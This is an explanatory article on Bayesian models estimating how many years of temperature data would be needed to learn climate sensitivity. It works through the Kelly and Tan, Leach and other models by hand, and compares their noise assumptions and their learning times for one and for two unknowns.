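# How long it would take to learn climate sensitivity: Bayesian estimates and what a similar model for AI risk would need

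## What is climate sensitivity, and what does it mean to learn it?

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface warms when the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius published the first estimate in 1896. In 1979, a report from the US National Academy of Sciences put the figure between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, a range wide enough to include quite different futures. Scientists can't measure climate sensitivity directly, so they infer it, in part from the temperature record, which also reflects influences other than carbon dioxide. Since the late 1990s, economists and climate scientists have built models to estimate how many more years of that record they would need to learn its value.

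### From carbon dioxide to degrees

The Earth absorbs energy from the Sun and sends it back to space as heat radiation. At a steady temperature the two flows balance. Extra carbon dioxide lets less heat escape, so the planet warms until it radiates enough to restore the balance. Radiative forcing is the change in the energy balance, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases or other agents cause before the surface has warmed in response. Aerosols, fine airborne particles that come largely from pollution, have a cooling effect because they reflect sunlight. *The Earth’s Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021) puts the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 3.93 watts per square metre, give or take 0.47. Forcing grows with the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, so going from the pre-industrial 280 parts per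 million to 560 adds the same forcing as going from 560 to 1,120. *Learning and Climate Feedbacks* (Kelly and Tan, 2013) uses this rule in its model of climate and economy.

On its own that push would warm the surface by a bit more than 1 °C, according to Hausfather (2018), in *How scientists estimate ‘climate sensitivity’*. The rest comes from feedback, meaning changes that warming sets off and that add to the warming or reduce it. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas. Melting sea ice exposes dark water, which absorbs more sunlight. Clouds change as well, through processes too small for global climate models to represent directly, and they contribute more to the overall uncertainty than any other feedback. Hwang, Tol and Hofkes, in *Active Learning and Optimal Climate Policy*, gather all of this into a single feedback parameter, *f*:

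sensitivity = λ₀ / (1 − *f*)

Here λ₀ is the warming without any feedback, about 1.2 °C in their model. Each degree of warming brings a further *f* of a degree, which brings *f* × *f* more, and so on, and the series adds up to 1/(1 − *f*). As *f* approaches one, the sensitivity grows without limit. (The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses "climate feedback parameter" for a related quantity in different units.)

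The formula gives the equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide after the oceans have finished adjusting, which takes centuries. The transient climate response (TCR) is more useful for nearer-term questions. The glossary of the IPCC's *AR6 WGI Report* (2021) defines it as the warming reached when carbon dioxide, rising by 1% a year, has doubled, which happens in year 70. TCR is lower than ECS because the oceans are still absorbing heat at that point. Forster and colleagues give best estimates of 3 °C for ECS and 1.8 °C for TCR, with a 90% range for ECS of 2 to 5 °C.

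The figures below use the logarithmic rule to show what values within that range would mean. They count only carbon dioxide and assume that its concentration stays constant once reached.

| ECS | Feedback parameter | Eventual warming at 408 parts per million (the level in 2018) | Concentration that eventually brings 2 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 0.40 | 1.1 °C | 560 parts per million |
| 3 °C | 0.60 | 1.6 °C | 444 parts per million |
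| 5 °C | 0.76 | 2.7 °C | 369 parts per million |

If climate sensitivity is 2 °C, a society that wants to stay below 2 °C of warming has until carbon dioxide doubles, which Hausfather expected around 2060 without efforts to cut emissions. If it is 5 °C, carbon dioxide had passed the concentration that leads to 2 °C of warming well before 2018.

The warming so far, which Forster (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, put at 1.37 °C from human activity in 2025, is not enough to determine climate sensitivity. The oceans are still warming in response to past emissions, and aerosols have offset an uncertain part of the greenhouse effect. Figures from the 2021 assessment allow a rough calculation. By 2019, human activity had produced a net forcing of 2.72 watts per square metre and about 1.29 °C of warming. Some 0.79 watts were still going into heating the planet, mostly the oceans,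 so the warming had offset the other 1.93 watts. Scaling the warming up to the 3.93 watts of a full doubling of CO₂ gives a sensitivity of 2.6 °C. But the assessed range for the net forcing is 1.96 to 3.48 watts, mainly because of aerosols, and using those two values with the same observed warming gives sensitivities of 4.3 °C and 1.9 °C. The calculation also assumes that feedbacks keep their present strength, whereas Forster and colleagues expect them to amplify warming more as its geographical pattern shifts. They therefore treat the historical record as good evidence against a low ECS but, by itself, poor evidence against a high one.

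Global temperature also varies from year to year and decade to decade without any forcing, which is called internal variability. In the model of Hwang and colleagues, the random part of a year's global temperature, including measurement error, has a standard deviation of about 0.1 °C. Human-induced warming currently runs at 0.27 °C per decade, or 0.027 °C a year, so the noise in any one year is nearly four times that year's signal. Averaging over several years greatly reduces this noise. A policy brief from IGCC, the project behind the annual indicators, attributes 1.24 °C of the 1.26 °C average warming observed over 2016–2025 to human activity.

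### Updating on evidence

*Learning and climate change* (O'Neill, Crutzen and colleagues, 2006) defines learning as acquiring new information that changes our assessment of uncertainty. Learning in this sense need not reduce uncertainty, and a decade of surprising observations could well increase it. The models represent our assessment of uncertainty as a probability distribution over possible sensitivities. Bayes' rule updates the distribution from before an observation (the prior) to the distribution after it (the posterior).

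Bayes' rule can be illustrated with two hypotheses. Suppose that the sensitivity is either moderate, in which case the next decade should warm by 0.2 °C, or high, in which case it should warm by 0.3 °C. Internal variability adds bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. An observer starts with a 20% probability on the high value, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the decade then warms by exactly 0.3 °C. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. The ratio here is about 1.65, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.41, and the probability of a high sensitivity rises from 20% to 29%. The moderate value is still more than twice as probable as the high one, even though the observed warming exactly matched the prediction for high sensitivity.

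The posterior now serves as the prior for the following decade. If every later decade also warms by 0.3 °C, the observer needs nine decades in total to reach 95%. Someone who began at 1% instead of 20% would need sixteen. With half the noise, the first observer would need only three. These numbers are invented, and real models use a continuous range of sensitivities and often include other unknowns, but the time needed to learn sensitivity still depends on the starting prior, how far apart the hypotheses' predictions are, how large the noise is, and how sure one wants to be.

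### Where the evidence comes from

Most models of learning time simulate learning from only one source, the lengthening record of surface temperature and, in some models, ocean heat. Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier (2025), in *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, describe the usual method: researchers simulate future observations with a climate model and work out how far these would narrow the estimate. They also give two reasons to expect the real record to become more informative. Carbon dioxide keeps accumulating, so its effect stands out more clearly from internal variability, and clean-air laws are reducing the aerosols that mask it. The focus on this record is understandable because its future contribution is easy to simulate. Each year adds a temperature reading with noise of roughly known size, whereas nobody can predict when researchers will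 better understand clouds.

Yet much of the learning so far has come from research on processes and past climates. In *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for the IPCC's 2021 report, Allan, Arias and colleagues list four lines of evidence: the physics of individual feedbacks, the warming since industrialisation, ancient climates such as the coldest part of the last ice age some 20,000 years ago, and statistical relations between climate models' sensitivities and observed changes. They attribute the recent narrowing of the range to combining these sources and understanding their weaknesses better, rather than to a single breakthrough. Kelly and Tan leave research out of their model and say in a footnote that its findings must eventually be confirmed in the data before uncertainty is fully resolved. That is fair for full resolution, but evidence from the ice age is also data, and scientists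 can use it without waiting for the planet to warm.

A third way to learn is to change emissions on purpose and watch what happens. In *Optimal learning on climate change*, van Wijnbergen and Willems (2015) analyse this with a model of two hypotheses. Under the first, temperature rises in proportion to emissions. Under the second, it follows a natural trend that emissions do not affect. At one level of emissions both hypotheses imply the same rise, and near that level even a long record is not enough to distinguish them, but a sharp change in emissions would be. They argue that cutting emissions is a better experiment than increasing them, because nobody can take the extra gases back if the first hypothesis is true. Their precedent is acid rain in Norway, where lakes and streams became less acidic after drastic cuts in sulphur emissions, and few people still doubted that humans were the cause.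 The experiment tests whether emissions cause warming at all. Van Wijnbergen and Willems deliberately leave aside the size of the sensitivity, because they think we would learn little about it even from extreme data.

Economists divide these sources into passive learning, which uses data that arrive anyway, and active learning, which somebody speeds up by acting or spending, whether through an experiment on emissions or a larger research budget. Authors use these labels differently. Hwang and colleagues reserve "active" for investment in better observation and call learning from emissions experiments "experimentation". *The Curious Role of "Learning" in Climate Policy* (Webster 2000) uses "active" even for watching the climate and updating one's beliefs.

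### The case for waiting

The speed of learning matters to policy because of the argument that we should do less now since we will know more later, which Webster called the most common argument in the policy debate. A wait-and-learn policy delays costly precautions until evidence has reduced the uncertainty.

Its defenders can draw on a respectable economic argument. *Uncertainty is the Friend of Delay* (2007), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, borrows from the theory of financial options, in which uncertainty raises the value of keeping a choice open. The post describes a choice among a hundred doors, each leading to a room that is hard to leave, with a little more learned each year about what is behind them. If the rooms are much alike, one may as well choose now, but waiting is better if they differ greatly. The post concludes that delaying major climate decisions is rational,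 provided our knowledge is growing faster than the danger.

David Friedman, in *Climate*, objects to the usual reply of replacing the uncertain range with its expected value and acting on that, because the question is what to do *now*. Waiting raises the cost of dealing with the problem, but it also brings information about which precautions are worth taking. To show that the cost of waiting is bearable, he cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that putting off action for fifty years would cost $4.1 trillion, which Friedman works out at less than a tenth of a percent of world output a year. But if we are confident that a ton of carbon dioxide does at least five dollars of damage, he writes, any measure that costs less than that per ton is worth taking today, and a modest carbon tax could go up or down as information comes in.

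Climate modelling has given the position some support. In 1991 Schlesinger and Jiang, in *Revised projection of future greenhouse warming*, calculated that delaying a twenty-year shift to lower emissions by ten years would make only a small difference to warming in 2100, whether the sensitivity was 0.5 °C or 4.5 °C. Lempert and Hammitt (1993), in *Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare*, wanted to use the time for research into cleaner technology, institutional reform and technical aid to developing countries, so that large cuts would be possible later if needed. A 2014 commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more confident about the timing, expecting information "in the next few years" that might change the estimated cost of emissions, probably downwards. Part of its case was that warming had almost stopped in the late 1990s, a claim that the record since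 then has not supported.

All of these arguments involve a length of time, stated or not. Schlesinger and Jiang's finding covers a delay of ten years, and Marginal Revolution's condition depends partly on the speed of learning. At the present pace, human-induced warming increases by 0.27 °C in ten years and by about 1.35 °C in fifty, which is roughly as much as people have caused so far. Carbon dioxide also stays in the air for a very long time, so a society that discovers late that the sensitivity is high cannot quickly undo its past emissions. Kelly and Tan describe economists as split on this point. Nordhaus holds that severe climate change would show in the data within fifty years, early enough to correct course, whereas Martin Weitzman argued that the climate's inertia makes later learning much less useful. The learning time alone cannot settle the dispute, because the costs of cutting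 emissions and of climate damage also matter. But the case for waiting is much stronger if learning takes fifteen years than if it takes centuries, and published estimates range from under two decades to thousands of years.

A learning-time model starts with an assumed true sensitivity, a prior and a level of noise. It generates an artificial climate record and updates the prior on that record year by year. The output is the number of years until the observer meets a stated learning criterion, such as rejecting, with 95% confidence, every value more than 5% away from the true sensitivity.

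## How does a model turn a temperature record into a learning time?

Kelly and Tan's model is a good one to take apart, because its whole climate fits on one line:

T(t) = b₁ × T(t−1) + b₂ × log₂(M/M₀) + noise

T(t) is the warming since pre-industrial times in year t, M is the amount of greenhouse gas in the air, and M₀ is the pre-industrial amount. The first term is the warming carried over from last year, and b₁ is the fraction carried over. The middle term is the warming that greenhouse gases add each year, which equals b₂ when M is double M₀. The noise is a new random shock each year. The observer knows everything in the equation except b₁ and the shocks.

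Kelly and Tan set b₂ at 0.966 °C and start from a best guess for b₁ of 0.65. Suppose that greenhouse gases doubled overnight and then stayed at that level. Leaving out the noise, the first year would bring 0.97 °C of warming. In the second year 65% of that would carry over and the push would add another 0.97 °C, which makes 1.59 °C. The third year would reach 2.00 °C. The steps keep shrinking until one more year changes nothing, which happens when T = b₁T + b₂. Solving for T gives the equilibrium climate sensitivity:

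ECS = b₂ / (1 − b₁)

With these values it is 2.76 °C. The formula has the same shape as the one with *f*, and Kelly and Tan do call b₁ the climate feedback parameter. But in their equation b₁ also sets the pace of warming, and at 0.65 the model covers 88% of the distance to equilibrium in five years, whereas the real oceans take centuries. (A version with a separate ocean layer learns somewhat more slowly.)

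### What a single year teaches

To get at b₁, the observer subtracts the known push from this year's temperature. The remainder, H, is b₁ times last year's warming, plus noise:

H = b₁ × T(t−1) + noise

The points on a chart of H against last year's warming scatter around a straight line with slope b₁. In *Solar Geoengineering, Learning, and Experimentation*, Kelly, Heutel and colleagues (2021) extend this kind of model to deliberately cooling the planet with reflective particles. They describe the observer's task as a linear regression, in which the observer has to judge after an unusually warm year how much of the warmth came from strong feedback and how much came from weather.

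Dividing H by the previous year's warming, T, gives an estimate of b₁ from a single year. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the estimate has a standard deviation of σ/T, because the same error in temperature matters less when it is divided by more warming. The estimate's precision, which is one over its variance, is therefore T²/σ².

Kelly and Tan assume bell curves for both the noise and the prior on b₁, and this makes Bayes' rule very simple. The exponent of a bell curve is a quadratic, and the precision determines how steep it is. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds two such exponents, and the sum of two quadratics is another quadratic. The posterior is therefore a bell curve too, with

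new precision = old precision + T²/σ²

The new mean is a weighted average of the old mean and the year's own estimate, with the two precisions as weights.

The model's first update starts from 2005, with 0.73 °C of warming and greenhouse gases 36% above their pre-industrial level, so the push is 0.42 °C. The prior on b₁ has a standard deviation of 0.13, which is a precision of 59. Kelly and Tan set σ at 0.11 °C. The observer expects 0.90 °C for the next year, but suppose the measured temperature is 1.00 °C. Subtracting the push gives an H of 0.58, and dividing by 0.73 gives an estimate for b₁ of 0.79, with a precision of 44. The weighted average of this estimate and the prior mean is 0.71, and the new standard deviation is 0.098. This one warm year raises the central value for climate sensitivity from 2.76 °C to 3.3 °C.

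The observer learns this much in one year because the prior is weak relative to the data. Its precision of 59 is equivalent to only about 1.3 years of observations at the 2005 level of warming. Kelly and Tan take the prior from Roe and Baker's survey of climate models, and note that it rests on physical models rather than on statistical analysis of the temperature record. The observer therefore starts in 2005 much as if no one had analyzed the earlier temperatures.

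In this example, the belief about b₁ became narrower, as it does every year in this model whatever temperatures are observed. But the range of sensitivities within one standard deviation widened slightly, from 2.0–4.4 °C to 2.5–5.0 °C, because the same step in b₁ changes sensitivity by more degrees when b₁ is high. So even in this model, an observation can leave the observer less sure about climate sensitivity, as O'Neill, Crutzen and colleagues warned.

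### Getting to within 5%

A belief that narrows every year never reaches complete certainty, so measuring a learning time requires a threshold for when it is narrow enough. For full learning, Kelly and Tan require the 95% confidence and 5% margin mentioned earlier, and they test the low and high sides separately. Only the modeller can apply these tests, because they require knowing the true value. A real observer could see that the posterior was narrow, but not whether it was close to the true value.

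We can work out by hand how long that takes in a simplified case. The calculation uses Kelly and Tan's parameters but, unlike their simulations, holds warming constant and assumes that the observer's mean for b₁ equals the true value of 0.65.

A sensitivity 5% above 2.76 °C corresponds to a b₁ of 0.6667, and one 5% below to 0.6316. The upper edge is nearer to the truth, only 0.0167 away, so it takes longer to reject. Rejecting it at the 5% level in a one-sided test means that the distance must be at least 1.645 posterior standard deviations. The required precision is therefore (1.645/0.0167)², or about 9,740. The prior supplies 59 of this and observations have to supply the other 9,681. At 1 °C of warming each year adds 1/0.0121, or 82.6, and at 1.5 °C it adds 186:

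- at a constant 1 °C: 9,681 / 82.6 = 117 years
- at a constant 1.5 °C: 9,681 / 186 = 52 years

Telling the two hypotheses apart takes so long because they predict nearly the same temperatures. At 1 °C of warming, sensitivities of 2.76 °C and 2.90 °C give predictions for the next year that differ by less than 0.02 °C, while weather typically shifts that year's temperature by 0.11 °C (σ). Doubling σ to 0.22 °C cuts the evidence from each year to a quarter and raises the waits to 469 and 208 years.

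Most observers would have to wait even longer. Random weather usually leaves the mean somewhat above or below the true value, which puts one of the two edges too close to the mean to reject. Suppose many observers lived through different weather in the same climate, at a constant 1 °C of warming. After 117 years, only about 7% of them would pass both tests. Half would pass after about 212 years, or after 94 years if the warming were 1.5 °C.

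The learning time depends heavily on the criterion for having learned. In the simplified case at 1 °C of warming, learning takes 32 years if the band is 10% on either side instead of 5%, and 235 years if the confidence required is 99% instead of 95%. Halving the standard deviation of b₁, another possible criterion, takes just over two years. Hwang and colleagues report a learning time of 51 years for an observer who sees only the temperature, but their criterion is halving the coefficient of variation of the sensitivity (its standard deviation divided by its mean). They warn that their result is therefore not directly comparable with Kelly and Tan's 64 years.

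### Signal and prior

The information gained in a year grows with the square of the warming, so a year at 0.2 °C of warming provides only a twenty-fifth as much as a year at 1 °C. Most of the learning therefore comes late, once the climate has changed a good deal. Anything that holds the temperature down also slows learning. Kelly, Heutel and colleagues found that a small or medium-sized deployment of reflective particles would slow learning because it brings the temperature change closer to zero, even though one might expect such an experiment to be informative. Cutting emissions also slows learning, but much less. When Kelly and Tan gave their planner more concern for the future, and hence a stricter climate policy, the 95% interval for the sensitivity after ten years was only 0.03 °C wider.

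T²/σ² is a special case of a general rule. The precision a year adds is the square of the unknown's effect on that year's temperature, divided by the variance of the noise. Jensen and Traeger (2013), in *Optimally Climate Sensitive Policy under Uncertainty & Learning*, derive this rule for a model in which the observer's bell curve describes the sensitivity itself. Their climate responds much more slowly than Kelly and Tan's. Starting in 2005 with the same amount of carbon dioxide in the air, one extra degree of sensitivity would make the next year about 0.09 °C warmer in Kelly and Tan's model and about 0.014 °C warmer in Jensen and Traeger's.

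The same temperature reading is therefore much less informative in Jensen and Traeger's model. Their main prior has a mean of 3 °C and a variance of 3. With their lowest noise setting, it would take about 70 years of observations at the 2005 level of carbon dioxide to match the weight of that prior, compared with 1.3 years in Kelly and Tan's model. Part of this gap comes from the noise figures, but most of it comes from how quickly the surface warms in each model. The speed of warming is probably the first thing to check when two learning times differ.

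The weight of the prior matters most when the prior is wrong. In the simplified case, at 1 °C of warming with a true b₁ of 0.65, suppose the observer starts from a mean of 0.78, which is one standard deviation too high and corresponds to a sensitivity of 4.4 °C. If weather variation pushes the estimate neither up nor down, the wait grows only from 117 to 128 years, because the prior is vague and the data soon outweigh it. With the same wrong mean but a standard deviation of 0.03 instead of 0.13, the wait is 276 years, which is 148 years longer than with the vague prior. If the mean had been right, the narrower prior would have shortened the wait by only 13 years, to 104. In Jensen and Traeger's model, where even a vague prior weighs as much as decades of data, an observer who expects 3 °C takes a long time to correct the mistake if the true value is 2 or 4 °C.

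All of this assumes that b₂ is known exactly. If it is not, the observer has to separate the effects of warming and greenhouse gases, which rise together over the century. *The Climate Change Learning Curve* (Leach, 2004) found that learning could then take thousands of years.

### How noisy is a year?

Kelly and Tan draw each year's shock independently of the last, but real internal variability carries over from year to year. El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperature, can straddle two calendar years, and slow changes in ocean circulation can keep the surface slightly warm or cool for a decade. A second warm year is then partly a repeat of the first, so averaging the two removes less noise than averaging two independent years would.

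In the simplest kind of memory, each year's shock is a fraction ρ of the previous year's shock plus something new. When the signal changes slowly, a standard approximation is that n years of such data carry about as much information as n × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent years. If ρ is 0.5, a year of data counts as four months, and the learning time rises from 117 years to about 350.

An observer who ignored this memory in the noise would see the posterior narrow as if the noise had no memory, which is three times too fast. The posterior would also converge on the wrong value, because b₁ measures how much warmth carries over from one year to the next, and lingering noise looks exactly like carry-over. At 1 °C of warming and with ρ at 0.5, the estimate of b₁ would end up about 0.009 too high. That error is more than half the distance to the edge of the 5% band, and extra years at the same level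 of warming would not remove it.

Published estimates of the noise also differ. Kelly and Tan report a standard deviation of 0.11 °C, or a variance of 0.0121, and say they took the variance from Leach. Jensen and Traeger state in a footnote that Leach, like an earlier model by Kelly and Kolstad, used a variance of 0.1, which would be a standard deviation of 0.32 °C. The two accounts of Leach's variance differ by a factor of about eight. Jensen and Traeger themselves estimate a variance of 0.042, or a standard deviation of 0.20 °C.

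The table gives the result of the simplified calculation for each figure. These results show how the noise alone would affect the learning time in Kelly and Tan's equation, and are not the learning times that the other papers found.

| Source of the noise figure | Variance | Standard deviation | Wait at 1 °C | Wait at 1.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | 0.010 | 0.10 °C | 97 years | 43 years |
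| Kelly and Tan | 0.0121 | 0.11 °C | 117 years | 52 years |
| Jensen and Traeger, own estimate | 0.042 | 0.20 °C | 407 years | 181 years |
| Jensen and Traeger, on earlier models | 0.1 | 0.32 °C | 968 years | 430 years |

The most likely explanation for the last row is that somebody read a standard deviation of about 0.1 as a variance. Hwang and colleagues, who rely on a separate estimate by Tol and De Vos, also arrive at a standard deviation of 0.10 °C. They split it into 0.08 °C of natural variability and 0.06 °C of measurement error, whose squares add up to the square of the total. Jensen and Traeger obtained the 0.042 by averaging temperatures over 174 countries and measuring the yearly fluctuations around a common trend over 109 years. Temperatures vary more over land than over the sea, so this average should be noisier than that of the whole globe. For a model of global temperature,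 0.10 or 0.11 °C looks like the better figure.

Jensen and Traeger also try larger variances. Economic damage depends on the weather in each country, which varies more than the global mean, so they use a variance of 0.2 to represent it. Their highest setting, 0.7, almost completely switches off learning so that they can study uncertainty by itself. In the simplified calculation, a variance of 0.7 would mean a wait of about 6,800 years at 1 °C of warming.

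### From one observer to an average

The hand calculation leaves out random variation in the weather and the rise in temperature over time, so Kelly and Tan use simulation to include both. They first fix a true sensitivity. For each year, the computer draws a random shock, calculates the temperature from the equation and updates the belief about b₁. The planner in the model chooses that year's emissions based on the current belief, and those emissions determine the next year's greenhouse gas level. The cycle then repeats, with each run covering 6,500 simulated years.

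A run of odd weather can undo a rejection, so Kelly and Tan record the first year from which the observer passes the tests and never fails them again. Full learning takes an average of 85 years by this rule, and 71 years if the first pass counts even when it does not last.

They repeat the simulation 150 times for each of 50 possible true sensitivities, with new shocks each time, and average the results. With a true sensitivity of 2.76 °C, full learning takes 63.8 years. The hand calculation for a constant 1.5 °C gave 52 years with perfect luck and 94 years for half of all observers to pass, so 63.8 years is about what one would expect if the climate keeps warming.

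Since nobody knows the true sensitivity, the last step is to average the learning time over all possible values, weighted by the prior. This average is the wait the observer should expect at the outset. It is longer than 63.8 years because high sensitivities take longer to learn, but the most extreme ones add little because the prior gives them little weight. Kelly and Tan give the average as 79.67 years in their text and 85.35 years in their table of results. They do not explain the difference, which is small compared with the effect of any of the assumptions above.

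Modellers call this design a perfect-model experiment, because the artificial data come from the same model that the observer then fits to them. Webster, Jakobovits and Norton (2008) also used it in *Learning about climate change and implications for near-term policy*, and found that learning takes longer if the rate at which the ocean absorbs heat is also unknown, unless the observer can use further data such as sea level. The modeller has thought of this unknown and given it a prior, but the design cannot show what happens when the equation itself is wrong, as it is when the noise is correlated from year to year. The observer's precision would still grow by T²/σ² a year, and after a century or so the observer would be confident of a value that might be far from the true one.

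How much this matters depends on how closely the equation resembles the climate, which researchers do not always check. Völz and Hinkel (2023), in *Climate learning scenarios for adaptation decision analyses*, reviewed the simulated learning paths used in a related field, the study of how to adapt to climate change. They found that studies rarely report how well these paths fit the underlying climate data, and judged most of the methods to be poorly grounded in climate science. They would keep the Bayesian updating but replace the simple equations with emulators, which are fast imitations of full climate models.

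## How long did the first models say learning would take?

Economists put learning into climate models before anyone had calculated how long it would take. Hwang and colleagues recount that in the models of the early 1990s, information arrived at set times regardless of what the planner did. A modeller could compare learning the truth in 2020 with learning it in 2050, but had to assume both dates.

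### One unknown: about 90 years

Kelly and Kolstad (1999), in *Bayesian learning, growth, and pollution*, calculated when learning would happen. In their model of optimal growth, a Bayesian planner runs the world economy to make people as well off as possible over time. Production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming damages the economy. Random weather obscures the warming, so the planner has to learn about the climate year by year. Hwang and colleagues count this as passive learning, even though the planner's choices affect the evidence, because the learning is a by-product of decisions about the carbon tax.

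Kelly and Tan wrote in 2013 that learning in Kelly and Kolstad's model was complete after about 90 years. It is less clear what the planner had learned by then, because two later papers, both co-written by Kelly, describe the unknown differently. Kelly and Tan said it was the ocean's heat capacity, meaning how much energy it takes to warm the water by a degree. In 2021, Kelly and colleagues said it was the forcing parameter, which measures how strongly carbon dioxide disturbs the energy balance. They also wrote that learning takes up to 100 years "to become informative", a weaker milestone than completion. Bauer and colleagues contradict the 2021 description by stating that all previous studies, including Kelly and Kolstad's, took the response of forcing to carbon dioxide as given.

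The difference matters because heat capacity is not part of climate sensitivity. An ocean that is harder to heat delays the warming but does not change how much the planet eventually warms. If heat capacity had been the only unknown, the planner would have known the sensitivity from the start, and the 90 years would be the time needed to learn how fast the planet warms. If the unknown was the forcing parameter, learning it to within 5% also means learning the sensitivity to within 5%, because the two are proportional.

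Kelly and Tan's temperature equation may reconcile the two accounts. In it, b₂, the warming that a doubling of greenhouse gases adds each year, equals the forcing from a doubling divided by the heat capacity. A planner who knows b₁, the fraction of warming carried over, but not b₂ can therefore attribute the uncertainty to either the forcing or the ocean's heat capacity. Either way, the sensitivity, b₂/(1 − b₁), is uncertain. Kelly and Kolstad's planner was probably learning b₂, since only this reading makes sense of both of Kelly's descriptions.

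A result of 90 years is also about what one would expect from the arithmetic. The calculation here uses Kelly and Tan's values again (b₁ = 0.65, b₂ = 0.966 °C and weather noise of 0.11 °C), but treats b₂ as the unknown. At a constant 1 °C of warming, a 5% error in b₂ changes each year's predicted temperature by 0.0175 °C. Rejecting an error of that size with 95% confidence takes (1.645 × 0.11/0.0175)², or about 107 years. At 1.5 °C of warming, it takes 48 years. The earlier calculation, with b₁ as the unknown, gave 117 and 52 years, so the wait is similar whichever of the two is uncertain, as long as the other is known. With a noise variance of 0.1, which Jensen and Traeger attribute to Kelly and Kolstad, the wait at 1 °C would be about 880 years. Unless Kelly and Kolstad's test was much looser, their 90 years is another sign that somebody mistook a standard deviation for a variance.

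The study's main weakness is that it has only one unknown, b₂. A planner who knows everything else about the climate can attribute every departure from the forecast to either weather or b₂, and the weather averages out over the years.

### Two unknowns: thousands of years

Leach added a second unknown. The planner in his model knows neither how long warmth persists (b₁) nor how strongly temperature responds to carbon (b₂). He presented this uncertainty as the central disagreement between people who worried about climate change and people who did not, which was whether emissions had caused the warming or a long run of warm years had happened by chance.

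The more persistent temperature is, the more plausible the second explanation becomes. If b₁ is 0.65, the effect of a warm year mostly fades within five years, and chance alone gives temperature a standard deviation of 0.14 °C. The 0.73 °C of warming that Kelly and Tan use for 2005 would then be five standard deviations above average. If b₁ is 0.98, the effects of same-sized shocks last for decades and accumulate, which raises the standard deviation to 0.55 °C. The same warming would then be only 1.3 standard deviations above average, and a climate with no human influence could easily produce it. An observer who doesn't know b₁ has to take both possibilities seriously.

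Leach concluded that learning could take on the order of thousands of years, contrary to earlier predictions that the uncertainty would be resolved quickly. Kelly and Tan say that his criterion for full learning is the same as theirs. When he put the learning model inside a model of optimal growth, the best policy depended on the mean of the planner's prior but not on its variance. The study appeared as a working paper in 2004, and the *Journal of Economic Dynamics and Control* published it in 2007.

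Later papers again simplify Leach's work, each naming only one unknown. Kelly and Tan write that it was the climate sensitivity, and Kelly and colleagues write that it was the persistence of temperature. Kelly and Tan also call their own average of about 80 years "roughly consistent" with Leach, but they can hardly mean his result for two unknowns, which is at least ten times as long.

### Why a second unknown costs so much

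Take two climates. In climate A, b₁ is 0.65 and b₂ is 0.966 °C, as before. In climate B, more warmth carries over (b₁ = 0.70) but greenhouse gases add less each year (b₂ = 0.828 °C). Both have a sensitivity of 2.76 °C. Suppose that greenhouse gases stay at the level that keeps the planet 1 °C warmer than it was before industry. The forecast for next year is then

- climate A: 0.65 carried over + 0.35 added = 1.00 °C
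- climate B: 0.70 carried over + 0.30 added = 1.00 °C

The forecasts therefore differ only after an unusual year, so an average year provides no evidence about which climate is the real one. If weather pushes the temperature up to 1.10 °C, the forecast for the next year is 1.065 °C in climate A and 1.070 °C in climate B. That gap is about a twentieth of the noise, so it takes around 625 years to tell the climates apart with 95% confidence. An observer who already knew that b₂ was 0.966 °C would need 13 years to tell a b₁ of 0.65 from one of 0.70, because the forecasts would differ by 0.05 °C every year.

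A sudden change would be far more informative. If greenhouse gases doubled overnight from their pre-industrial level, climate A would warm by 0.97 °C in the first year and climate B by 0.83 °C. The jump and the few years of further warming after it would provide as much evidence as the 625 steady years. But real concentrations rise gradually, and in this equation warming then lags them by about three years. The carried-over warmth and the newly added warmth therefore grow almost together, so it remains hard to tell how much of the warming is due to each.

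The mathematics is a small extension of the rule for one unknown, in which each year adds T²/σ² to the precision. Kelly and colleagues use a version with two unknowns, the persistence of temperature and the effectiveness of reflective particles. Applied to b₁ and b₂, it replaces the single precision with a two-by-two matrix:

new matrix = old matrix + (1/σ²) × [ T², T × L ; T × L, L² ]

T is last year's warming and L is log₂(M/M₀), the number of doublings of greenhouse gases so far. The belief about b₁ and b₂ is like a hill on a map, with b₁ running east, b₂ running north, and the height showing how probable each pair of values is. Each year's observation makes the hill steeper in only one direction, which depends on the ratio of T to L. Because that ratio barely changes from year to year, the hill becomes a long thin ridge, and the observer soon knows that the true pair lies somewhere along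 it, but not where. If the ratio changed a lot, the hill would shrink from all sides to a narrow peak.

If warming is a constant 1 °C, we can calculate how narrow the ridge is after a century. Suppose the observer starts with Kelly and Tan's prior on b₁, which has a standard deviation of 0.13, and no information about b₂. A century of measurements only halves the standard deviation of b₁, to 0.066. If the observer had known b₂, it would have fallen to 0.011.

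In this equation, though, all the pairs along the ridge have nearly the same sensitivity, as climates A and B do. The next table shows how the wait at a constant 1 °C depends on what is unknown and what is to be learned. All the waits are for 95% confidence and a 5% margin, and assume that the estimate happens to equal the true value despite the weather.

| Unknown | What the observer must know to within 5% | Wait |
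|---|---|---|
| b₁ only | the sensitivity | 117 years |
| b₂ only | the sensitivity | 107 years |
| b₁ and b₂ | the sensitivity | 107 years |
| b₁ and b₂ | b₁ | 1,480 years |
| b₁ and b₂ | b₂ | 5,200 years |

The last two waits are in the thousands of years, like Leach's, and neither more warming nor less weather noise would shorten them much. They barely change at 1.5 °C, because extra warming raises T and L together. Less noise doesn't shorten the wait for b₁ at all. It makes each forecast error smaller, but random weather is also the only thing that moves T without moving L, so the variation useful for learning b₁ shrinks just as much.

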